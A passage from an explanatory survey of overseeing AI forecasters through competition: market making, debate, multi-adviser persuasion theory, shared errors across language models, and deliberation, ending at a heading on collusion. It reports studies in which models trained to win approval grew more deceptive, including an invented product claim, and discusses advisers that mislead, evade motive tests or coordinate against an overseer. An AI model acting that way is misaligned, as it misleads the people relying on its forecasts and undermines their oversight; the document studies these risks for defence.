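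A commenter also objected that the predictions may never settle. Suppose a person has to estimate how many of a very large number of coins landed heads. The person sees only the coins that the adversary reveals and assumes that half of the others landed heads. If the market maker gives the right answer at the start and never changes it, the adversary earns nothing. The adversary does better by revealing a coin on some turns and not on others, because the market maker then can't foresee the person's final estimate and has to keep adjusting its prediction. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic adversary would take the current prediction as given and ignore how its own habits had shaped it. The commenter doubted that training would produce such a model, and Hubinger agreed that it was unknown whether his methods for enforcing myopia would work.

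A prediction can also be stable for the wrong reason. The adversary's first argument might change the engineer's mind and persuade them to read no further, and then no later argument could make a difference. Debate has the same weakness. Some questions may take people too long to settle. One commenter asked what the market maker would have predicted if someone in 1690 had asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea. Hubinger said he couldn't tell what a model would do with a question that takes people longer to settle than any in its training.

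### A test with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version in *From Competition to Coordination*. The same language model gave a probability in one role and argued against it in another. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgements. They compared the final answer with the model's first answer on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

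The results varied widely between models. The Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set, and the 8-billion-parameter version improved by 11 to 18. The average change for the GPT models ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.7, and for the Llama models from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5.0. The largest open GPT model got slightly worse on four of the five question sets. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8 percentage points more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger improvement over its own starting point.

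These figures don't test Hubinger's equilibrium. The researchers prompted the models instead of training them on the scores he describes, and their market maker revised its own answer, whereas his would predict a person's final opinion. They compared the results with a first answer, so some of the gain may have come from giving the model more time to think. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both roles would act in good faith, and say they have not explored how well the method works against deceptive models.

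## Relying on advisers with different biases

Scoring, debate and markets all work through a reward that the overseer controls, but a forecaster with enough at stake in the decision may accept losing some of that reward. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) assume that every AI adviser has its own aims and that none fully shares the overseer's. They ask when she can still do almost as well as she would with an adviser that fully shared her aims.

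### Persuasion between rivals

Their model extends Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender commits to a rule for what to say in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, so she can work out what each message implies and act on it. Lies don't fool her because she allows for them, but the sender can still gain by being vague.

In a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues, a judge benefits from having two biased advisers only if they respond to each other. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and acquits when the odds are even. A defence lawyer who wants acquittals reports half of the guilty defendants as guilty and everyone else as innocent. The "innocent" group is then half guilty, so the judge acquits everyone in it. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, says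 nothing, because a judge without information would convict everybody. If each adviser ignores the other, the judge wrongly acquits a third of all defendants and averages 5/3 instead of a perfect 2. A prosecutor who considered the lawyer's reports would gain by identifying the guilty people in the "innocent" group.

In the full game, several AI advisers have the same information. Their developers fix each adviser's behavior in advance, much as a company does when it releases a model. The overseer learns how the advisers behave, questions them all privately over several rounds, and then chooses an action. The advisers' payoffs depend on her action and its outcome, but not on whose advice she followed.

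### When opposite biases cancel

Let $u(a, y)$ be the value to the overseer of action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and $U_i(a, y)$ its value to adviser *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The main condition is that there are weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a, y) + c - u(a, y)\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

for every action and state. In words, some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes within ε of hers. She doesn't need to know the weights.

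Suppose a doctor consults two AI advisers, each built by a different drug maker and biased toward its maker's drug. Adviser A's utility is *u* + *b* and adviser B's is *u* − *b*, where *u* reflects how well the patient does, and *b* is positive if the doctor prescribes drug A and equally negative if she prescribes drug B. If the two utilities are averaged with equal weights, the biases cancel and leave *u*, however large *b* is.

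To see why this helps the doctor, suppose each drug is better for half of her patients. The better drug for a patient is worth 0.6, the other is worth 0.5, and *b* is 0.1. Adviser A then prefers drug A for every patient, and adviser B always prefers drug B.

| | Doctor's average result | Adviser A's | Adviser B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor knows nothing and always prescribes drug A | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
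| Doctor learns which drug is better | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Adviser B gains 0.15 by telling the doctor the truth, so the advisers can't both stay silent in equilibrium. Adviser A loses 0.05, but on average the two advisers gain 0.05, the same as the doctor. The general proof uses the same reasoning. Anything that helps the overseer also raises the weighted average of the advisers' utilities, so at least one of them gains from providing it.

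The argument fails if the advisers share a bias. Suppose both makers also gain whenever doctors prescribe either drug, which adds a bias *s* of 0.3 to the value each adviser places on either drug and nothing to the value of no drug. The average is now *u* + *s*, and no weighting removes *s*. Consider patients who can't take drug B. Most of them need drug A, so the doctor prescribes it unless someone tells her otherwise. For a few, drug A is worth 0.5 and no drug is worth 0.6. Adviser A values prescribing drug A to those few at 0.9 and adviser B values it at 0.7, while both value no drug at 0.6, so both prefer to keep quiet. With equal weights, ε is 0.15. The guarantee allows a loss of 2ε, or 0.3, and the doctor loses only 0.1 by prescribing drug A to these patients, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the mistake.

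A shared bias does no harm if it is the same for every option, because the constant *c* absorbs it. A small shared bias may also do no harm. For example, if *s* were 0.1, adviser B would value its rival's drug at only 0.5, so it would speak up.

### Three guarantees

The simplest guarantee applies when a single ideal adviser, one that fully shared the overseer's aims, could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the advisers know. In every equilibrium, she then does at most 2ε worse than she would with that ideal adviser. The proof considers what would happen if each adviser in turn switched to the ideal adviser's behaviour. It requires that the switch lead to the same decisions whichever adviser makes it, which is true if the adviser that switches tells her exactly what to do.

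Another guarantee covers cases where even an ideal adviser could give her only approximate values for each action. Small differences in what she learned could then tip her from one plan to another. To prevent this, she commits to reporting her beliefs honestly in the conversation and to choosing partly at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{\lambda \mu_a}$$

where $\mu_a$ is her estimate of the value of action *a* and a larger λ makes her choose the best-looking action more often. The randomness costs her at most ln(*n*)/λ for *n* actions, or about 0.035 with two plans and a λ of 20. Her information and the advisers' must also be substitutes, meaning roughly that learning one makes the other less useful. The guarantee is extremely weak in practice. With two plans, the formula promises her nothing until the conversation has run for more than a million billion rounds, although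 its worst-case bounds may be far too pessimistic.

In the guarantee that looks most usable, the overseer instead evaluates the advisers and consults only the one that gives her the best results on average. Her results are again at most 2ε worse than with an ideal adviser, and the proof needs no assumption about how much that adviser could teach her. If she were doing worse, any adviser could get itself chosen by behaving ideally, and at least one would gain from doing so. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) also has the receiver pick one adviser and finds that competition can lead the advisers to reveal all the information. According to Collina and colleagues, that result depends on the advisers being unsure of one another's aims and on each having some chance of sharing the receiver's.

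Choosing one adviser would suit a chief engineer who hires a single forecasting service, but she would have to know how good its advice is on average. A trial could measure this for repairs that succeed or fail within weeks, but it would take too long for leakage in year five.

All three results assume that each adviser acts alone, so they don't cover agreements among advisers. Reaching an equilibrium may also be difficult. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard in general, even with a fixed number of advisers, states and actions. This makes it at least as hard as finding equilibria in ordinary games. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and that their overseer must draw exactly the right conclusions from everything she hears.

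The guarantee also depends on the assumption that all the advisers know the same things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption, and the guarantee then covers only information that every adviser in the weighted average could supply. If only one adviser knows that the soil around the mains is corrosive, that adviser may have a reason to hide this, and no rival can reveal it.

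The same work shows that advisers may reveal nothing if they have to treat all customers alike, even when a version of the weighted-average condition holds. This can happen when each of two advisers wants one customer to know the truth but cares more about keeping it from the other. The problem disappears if the advisers can tailor their behaviour to each customer.

### Testing the condition on prompt variants

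Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect advisers can come close to a person's values. They wrote a prompt asking for everyday moral judgements and had GPT-4.1 rephrase it 100 times. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under each version, and its scores under the original prompt stood in for the person's values. In a second test, films were rated using 100 versions of another prompt, and the target was the average rating from real viewers.

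The best weighted average of all 100 variants had a squared error about 52 percent lower than that of the best single variant on ethics, and 71 percent lower on films. Letting the weights add up to something other than 1 increased the reduction on films to 75 percent. The researchers fitted the weights on one part of the data and tested them on the rest. Six more distinct starting prompts for each subject, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ethics, gave similar results.

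A plain average did badly, and on films it was further from the viewers' ratings than the best single variant was. This suggests that the variants shared errors. Collina and colleagues calculate how many advisers would satisfy the condition with equal weights if their errors were independent and averaged zero. For two actions and two states, about 1,000 advisers would bring ε down to 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, but no number is enough if the errors are all in the same direction.

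Prompt variants are therefore a limited substitute for separately trained models. Differences in wording alone can produce a useful spread of judgements, but the variants all share one model's training. In the ethics test, the target also came from that model, so the test could not reveal a moral blind spot that the model has and people lack. The film test is stronger because its target came from people. Separately trained models might differ more, or they might share errors because their training data is similar. Measuring how similar their errors are would help settle this.

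A third test is somewhat closer to a real market. It compared the answers of nine language models with those of individual Americans in opinion surveys. The best non-negative combination of the models consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model. But all these tests measure average error, whereas the theorem limits the largest error on any action and outcome that matters to the equilibrium. The average error can be small even if every adviser leans the wrong way on one decision.

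### Simulated competition

Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the overseer picks one adviser. They used small tables listing what each action is worth to her and to up to six advisers. Some tables were invented, and one came from film ratings, with fans of different genres as the advisers. Each adviser began with the policy that suited it best. The overseer picked the adviser whose policy served her best, and the others took turns making offers that were better for both her and themselves, until none could make such an offer.

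The overseer's result was never below the theoretical lower limit and was often well above it. Adding a second adviser improved it greatly in most cases. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports that competition did not always help when the condition failed. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works on small examples. It doesn't show how language models would compete, because a program calculated every move and the overseer knew exactly what each offer was worth.

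### When advisers compete for approval

Experiments with language models give a less favourable picture of competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model wrote pairs of pitches for a product from its Amazon description, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 different customers who each chose the pitch they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches, and another also taught it to predict the customers' reasons. Other tasks used election messages and social media posts.

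El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

The sales figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Both come from Llama, but from different training methods. Training Llama to imitate winning pitches raised its share of wins by 6.3 percentage points and its rate of deceptive pitches by 5.7 percent. Training it on the customers' reasons as well raised wins by 5.9 points and the rate of deceptive pitches by 14.0 percent, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of all pitches. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training.

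The strongest result was on social media, where disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent as the posts became more popular. Llama's posts also became more popular, but disinformation in them fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Across the three tasks, deceptive or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. With a different simulated audience, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but false claims in election messages did not. Competing for approval can therefore reward deception, but how much depends on the model and the audience.

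The simulated customers couldn't check the product, and the reward didn't depend on any later result, so the model wasn't penalised for a false claim about silicone. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. They found that human buyers preferred the trained model's pitches by about as much as the simulated customers had, but that test measured persuasion, not whether people noticed the false claims.

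A forecaster that the water company rewards for accuracy can expect to lose points for exaggerating Plan A's chances once the results come in. If its reward depended instead on the engineer approving the plan, the same exaggeration could only help it. A stake in the plan can still outweigh the lost points, but rewarding accuracy gives the forecaster a reason to be truthful.

### Whether the theorem rules this out

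The guarantees rule out the problem in *Moloch's Bargain* through two assumptions. The first is that the overseer knows how each adviser behaves. If an adviser calls every case silicone, she learns to ignore the word. The simulated customers saw only two pitches and had no such knowledge. An engineer would be closer to the customers' position if she were new to a forecaster, or if it had changed since she last checked its record.

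The theorem also requires that the advisers, taken together, care about results. A seller that only wants the engineer to choose its product gets the same utility whether or not the product works. Any weighted average of such sellers' utilities is also unaffected by whether the products work, so it can't closely match the aims of an engineer who cares about leakage. The two medical advisers satisfied the condition because both also wanted patients to recover.

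Advisers who only want to sell their preferred option may still reveal the truth if they all know it and want opposite things. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) proves that, in most cases, advisers with exactly opposed preferences reveal everything in every equilibrium. But Collina and colleagues note that the technical condition behind this result can't hold when there are more possible states of the world than actions. The result therefore doesn't apply to the engineer, who has only two plans to choose from but countless ways the next five years could go.

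Sellers who know only about their own products are harder to keep honest. Suppose two suppliers each know whether their own lining is sound, and each lining independently has a 40 percent chance of being sound. The engineer gains 1 from a sound lining, loses 1 from an unsound one, and buys if the odds of soundness are at least even. If both suppliers are honest and she chooses at random between two sound linings, each makes a sale 32 percent of the time. If one supplier also describes two thirds of its unsound linings as sound, its claims of soundness are right only half the time. That is just enough for the engineer to accept them whenever the rival's lining is unsound, so the dishonest supplier makes a sale 48 percent of the time. Her average gain falls from 0.64 to 0.40.

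Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study sellers of this kind. They prove that if the buyer commits in advance to how she will act on each belief she might form, she can make honesty an equilibrium and get the best possible result. The engineer could, for example, refuse any lining that the reports leave in doubt. A supplier that exaggerated would then lose its sales, and if the suppliers were honest, she would never be in doubt. But a forecast about year five always leaves some doubt, so she would have to distinguish honest uncertainty from deliberate vagueness.

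## Whether different AI forecasters make the same mistakes

Forecasters with no stake in the decision can still mislead the engineer if they are all wrong in the same way. Suppose two forecasters both estimate that the new lining has a 90 percent chance of lasting, when the real chance is 50 percent. Zero-sum scoring gives each of them zero whether the lining lasts or fails, because they are equally accurate. In a debate, neither would challenge that estimate, and in a market, neither would trade at a price of 0.90. A forecaster could gain by correcting the mistake only if it detected the mistake first.

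A shared error is a mistake that several forecasters make in the same direction on the same question, whatever its cause. The more common such errors are, the less a rival forecaster protects the overseer.

### What more forecasters can correct

Averaging forecasts works because some are too high and others too low. If the errors are unrelated and average zero, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error only 1/*n* as large as a single forecast's. Related errors cancel less. Their correlation, *r*, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. When every pair of forecasters has the same correlation, *n* forecasters are worth only as much as

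$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Three forecasters count as | Ten count as | Any number counts as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts removes 15 percent of a single forecaster's squared error, and averaging a thousand removes only 23 percent. If the errors were independent, averaging three would remove 67 percent.

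An engineer who compares forecasts instead of averaging them faces the same kind of limit. Suppose each of three forecasters misleads her 10 percent of the time, and half of those mistakes have a common cause, such as a flawed trade report that all three have read. The common cause makes all three mislead her together 5 percent of the time. Separate causes add only about 0.01 percent, so the total is still about 5 percent, and it would be about the same with a hundred forecasters. If all the mistakes were independent, three forecasters would agree in misleading her only 0.1 percent of the time.

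### Measuring shared errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and asked them to reply with only a probability. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data, but removing 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and with near certainty left the mean almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but that figure is the limit for any number of models whose errors are this correlated, and three are worth only 1.18.

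This is a fair estimate of how little averaging would help, but it is much weaker evidence that the models share a bias. Every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome, which is partly luck. Two honest forecasters who knew the real probability of every event would make identical forecasts, so the correlation between their errors would be 1. Or suppose every question is a coin toss and each forecaster reports 50 percent plus or minus a random slip, typically of ten percentage points. Even if their slips are unrelated, the correlation between their errors is 0.96.

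The correlation would also be high for forecasters about as accurate as the ones Spiro tested. Suppose two forecasters are well calibrated, so events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that half of all questions resolve "yes", and that the two sets of forecasts are related only because both contain some information about the outcome. If each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.175, the average for the three models, their errors will have a correlation of 0.70. (Spiro scores only the "yes" side of each question, which gives half the value of the two-sided Brier score used earlier.) The real models were less well calibrated, so 0.70 is only a rough guide, but it is not far below 0.77.

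To isolate shared bias, researchers would have to compare each forecast with the real probability instead of the outcome. Nobody knows the real probability of a one-off event, but a more accurate forecast could be used in its place. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, about half that of the models. Researchers could subtract the community's forecast from each model's and calculate the correlation between the differences, which would remove much of the effect of luck in how events turned out.

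That comparison could miss mistakes that people and models share. Before the release of ChatGPT, the community's biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases, although five areas are too few for a firm conclusion (p = 0.053). Events that repeat many times would be a better reference. If the company relined the mains in 200 similar districts, the share of successes would be close to the real probability of success.

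The results show clearer evidence of one shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Luck would typically shift an average over 568 questions by only about 2 points. If forecasters overestimated both of the engineer's plans by the same amount, she would still choose the better one, but she might approve it when she should have rejected both.

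GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, before AI systems caught up with superforecasters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports similar results for four Claude models and two Qwen models on events from Polymarket. The mean correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.62 for events after their training data ended and 0.42 for earlier events. One explanation is that the models all keep their forecasts for unfamiliar events close to how often such events usually happen, so they miss the same exceptions.

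Squared errors also depend on the outcome, which is the same for both models, but comparing pairs of models on the same events reduces this problem. For the later events, the correlation between squared errors was 0.75 for two Claude models and 0.53 for a Claude model and a Qwen model. Luck alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so choosing models from different developers probably reduces shared error.

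### Questions with a fixed answer

Luck in the outcome is not a problem when the answer is a fixed quantity. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. They measured error in powers of ten and split it into a model's general tendency to guess too high or too low, an extra error that the model repeats every time it answers a particular question, and a random part that changes with each answer. A team of *n* copies of one model then has an expected squared error of

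$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{n}$$

where μ is the general tendency, *A* is the average square of the repeated error and *B* is the average square of the random part. Adding copies reduces only the last term.

That term was small. Errors from copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty copies counted as about 1.1 independent estimators. The error of a team of thirty copies was a median of 1.7 percent lower than a single copy's. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty different models would count as 1.65 independent estimators.

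All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which shifted their answers towards a million. This tendency explained only about 17 percent of the repeated error, and the models still tended to err in the same direction on the same questions after the researchers corrected for it. Similar training data could cause this, but so could misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. Removing the 5.5 percent of questions with a suspect answer changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 percent, so mistakes in the key are probably not the main cause. The models were fairly small and made rough estimates rather than forecasts, but the study shows that models can share large errors even when luck plays no part.

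### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

The most accurate AI forecasters, which an engineer would naturally choose, may also be the most alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set of questions, tested with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

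More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for whether models shared a developer. In the 71-model set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a 5.5-point rise in agreement, compared with only 2.2 points for sharing a developer. Using the best model from each of two companies may therefore provide less variety than an overseer would expect from separate developers.

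Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. The simplest version of the measure therefore counts only agreement beyond that level:

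$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models agreed on 91 percent of questions, the result would be 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities the models give each answer. When Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

The researchers also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI model judging a debate between forecasters may therefore favour a debater that shares its mistakes.

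In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how much these results prove, since models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they repeated both analyses and allowed for question difficulty as well as model accuracy, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But this method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if every model has the same blind spot, the question just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other developers, which gave a broader picture of which questions were hard. The researchers could not tell how much of the agreement came from the questions' difficulty and how much from a lack of variety among the models.

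Shared mistakes harm the engineer equally whatever their cause, but the remedy may depend on the cause. If century-old mains are simply hard to predict, another developer's model will probably predict them badly too. If most models have never been given records from old pipe networks, a forecaster that has been given them could correct the others.

### Letting forecasters compare their reasoning

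Cooperative deliberation is a more practical way to test whether forecasters share errors. Forecasters show one another their forecasts and reasons, then revise their forecasts. A forecaster can correct another's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one, so groups of different models should improve more than groups of copies of one model.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* had groups of three models deliberate on 202 Metaculus questions. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deliberated with the same background information, the log loss of their median forecast (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) fell from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4 percent (p = 0.017). When each model had different information, the improvement was about as large but could have been chance (p = 0.18). Groups of three copies of the same model got slightly worse, by 0.008 with different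 information and 0.020 with the same information, though those changes could also have been chance. The paper did not correct for making four comparisons, and a correction would leave its one significant result just short of the usual threshold.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same pattern with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The three models chatted for up to ten rounds and tried to reach a consensus. When they estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs, their consensus had a 16 percent lower squared error than the average of their opening estimates. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing measurable from discussion, either on this task or when judging which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted.

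The researchers did not test copies on forecasting, but they had mixed groups predict group winners and knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup. The discussion groups' combined forecasts were more accurate than the average of independent forecasts for 31 of 44 events. They were also statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's prices, although the models had no news about the teams.

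A single model often did better than the mixed group. Gemini alone was more accurate than the groups on the jars and the World Cup, as was Claude on the conference papers. If the engineer knew which forecaster was best for her question, she might do better to consult only that one. But the best model changed from task to task, and on a new kind of question she would have no past results to show her which model was best.

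Copies of the same model may still benefit from discussion if they start with different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, 2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini up to 30 documents for each of 375 Polymarket questions. All three copies saw half of the documents, and the rest were divided among them. After the copies exchanged their reasoning, their Brier score improved from 0.206 to 0.178. The score was 0.193 when every copy saw every document, and 0.211 when copies with different documents exchanged only their probabilities.

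Over three runs of the same test, the average after discussion was 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The benefit of discussion was therefore consistent across runs, but it is less certain that dividing the documents among the forecasters works better than giving all of them to everyone. Three rounds of forecasts gave a worse result than two.

### Making forecasters more different

Running one model several times is the easiest way to get several forecasts, but it provides the least variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a market of ten copies of a small Llama model answered 67.6 percent of quiz questions correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, and a market of forty copies did no better.

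Mixing model families reduced shared mistakes the most. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. At a correlation of 0.40, any number of forecasters would still be worth at most 2.5 independent ones. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Making the model's answers more random also lowered the correlation, but forecasters can differ just by making new mistakes, and at the highest setting accuracy fell to 62 percent.

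Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity between copies to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. They compared public versions of the Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 percent.

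A model that becomes more confident in its answers repeats them more consistently, so these results don't show that preference training makes different developers' models more alike. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, which focuses on common misconceptions, and models may share these misconceptions because people do.

Variety can improve an average forecast because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts, minus their average squared distance from the average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies this identity to language models. Suppose one forecaster gives Plan A a 90 percent chance of success, another gives it 50 percent, and the plan succeeds. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average forecast, 70 percent, has a squared error of 0.09, which is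 0.04 lower because the forecasters disagree. Adding an inaccurate forecaster increases the disagreement, but it can increase the average error by more.

The researchers then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, even though that model ranked third on its own. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two made similar forecasts.

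This is some evidence that separate development or special training can produce useful differences between strong models. But the researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they reported no confidence intervals, so other questions might favour a different team.

An overseer can also use past questions to learn how much weight to give each forecaster. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after all the models' training data ended. As in the tests of the weighted-average condition, unequal weights did much better than a plain average (Brier scores of 0.241 and 0.313). Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights, while a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. Nine models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them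 lowered the combined forecast.

A forecaster that always answered 50 percent would score 0.25 on that scale, so the weights may mainly have corrected overconfidence. Negative weights would also be risky with untrusted forecasters, because one that knew its weight was negative could push the combined forecast towards Plan A by criticising Plan A.

The easiest difference for the engineer to control is probably the evidence each forecaster sees. She could give one the soil surveys, another the manufacturer's trials and a third the records of other utilities. But zero-sum scoring relies on rivals that know the same things, and Hudson ensures this by using two versions of one model, which makes shared errors especially likely. The engineer might therefore need both similar forecasters, whose competition removes the incentive to steer her, and differently informed ones, which look for mistakes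 that the similar ones would share.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Agreement among forecasters is reassuring only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. In the example, each of three forecasters misleads the engineer 10 percent of the time. Assuming misleading forecasts always differ clearly from honest ones, agreement among all three lowers the chance that they are misleading her to 0.14 percent if their mistakes are independent, but only to about 6 percent if half of the misleading has a common cause.

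Disagreement is more useful. With the common cause, the forecasters disagree in 14 percent of decisions. If the engineer investigated all of those, she would find every case in which only one or two forecasters misled her, but none of the cases with a common cause.

An overseer should collect the forecasts before the forecasters talk to one another. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of rough estimates, three rounds of discussion between copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93 percent but barely changed the error they shared. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. An overseer who saw only the answers given after discussion could mistake their agreement for evidence that they were right.

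A dissenting forecaster may be wrong. *TimeSeek* (2026) analyzes 303 cases in which a Claude model differed from a prediction market by more than 20 percentage points. Claude was right in 80.9 percent of the cases where the market odds were near even, but in only 19.8 percent of those where the odds strongly favored one answer. The engineer should therefore take dissent more seriously when the other evidence is weak. The researchers do not regard this pattern as a tested rule for trading, and it would be no safer as a rule for approving plans.

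An untrusted forecaster could also disagree on purpose. If the engineer delays a plan whenever forecasts differ, a single false warning can hold it up. She can limit such warnings by asking the dissenting forecaster for a reason she can check, and by scoring its forecast if the plan goes ahead.

### Honest mistakes and a shared motive

Suppose three forecasters all say that Plan B will probably fail, but its real chance of success is 60 percent. They may have read the same outdated study of water pressure, or they may all stand to gain if the company chooses Plan A. The engineer can't tell which explanation is right from the forecasts alone.

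You can't tell from the correlation between forecasters' errors whether they are honest or misleading. Begin and colleagues instructed some of their copies to bet against the truth. Pairs of misleading copies had an error correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.70 for honest pairs. A test that treated high correlation as a sign of dishonesty would have flagged the honest forecasters.

Honest errors are easier to correct. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains by finding a mistake its rivals have missed, so new evidence can end the agreement. The engineer can also use past results to adjust for a general bias, though Fortuna and Bertalanič found that such an adjustment removed the models' overall bias but not their errors on particular questions.

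Neither remedy is reliable when the forecasters share a motive to mislead. If they all benefit from Plan A, they have an incentive to ignore new evidence for Plan B, unless the reward for accuracy outweighs that benefit. If they mislead the engineer only when a decision depends on their forecasts, their past results on other questions may show no bias to correct.

The engineer could look for a motive by changing who benefits while keeping the facts the same, for example by swapping the suppliers' names in the two plans or presenting the choice as a historical case that no longer matters. A mistake about water pressure should remain after these changes. If the forecast changes with the supplier's name, that suggests the forecaster has a stake in which supplier is chosen. A forecaster that recognised the test could still pass it by answering honestly that time.

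The damage also depends on how many forecasters have a motive to mislead. In the quiz experiments, when one of ten copies was trying to mislead the others, discussion produced correct answers 74.0 percent of the time and a market 67.6 percent. When nine of the ten were trying to mislead, accuracy fell to 44.0 percent for discussion and 59.6 percent for the market. These copies were instructed to mislead, but forecasters that share a motive might also learn to coordinate, even without communicating.

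## Whether rival forecasters could coordinate

Forecasters that share a motive can do more damage if they act on it together. Collusion is any coordination among forecasters that benefits them at the overseer's expense, even if they never communicate. Zero-sum scoring gives each forecaster a reason to betray its partners. The example of the water company's two plans shows how strong that reason is.

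### When both forecasters tell the same lie

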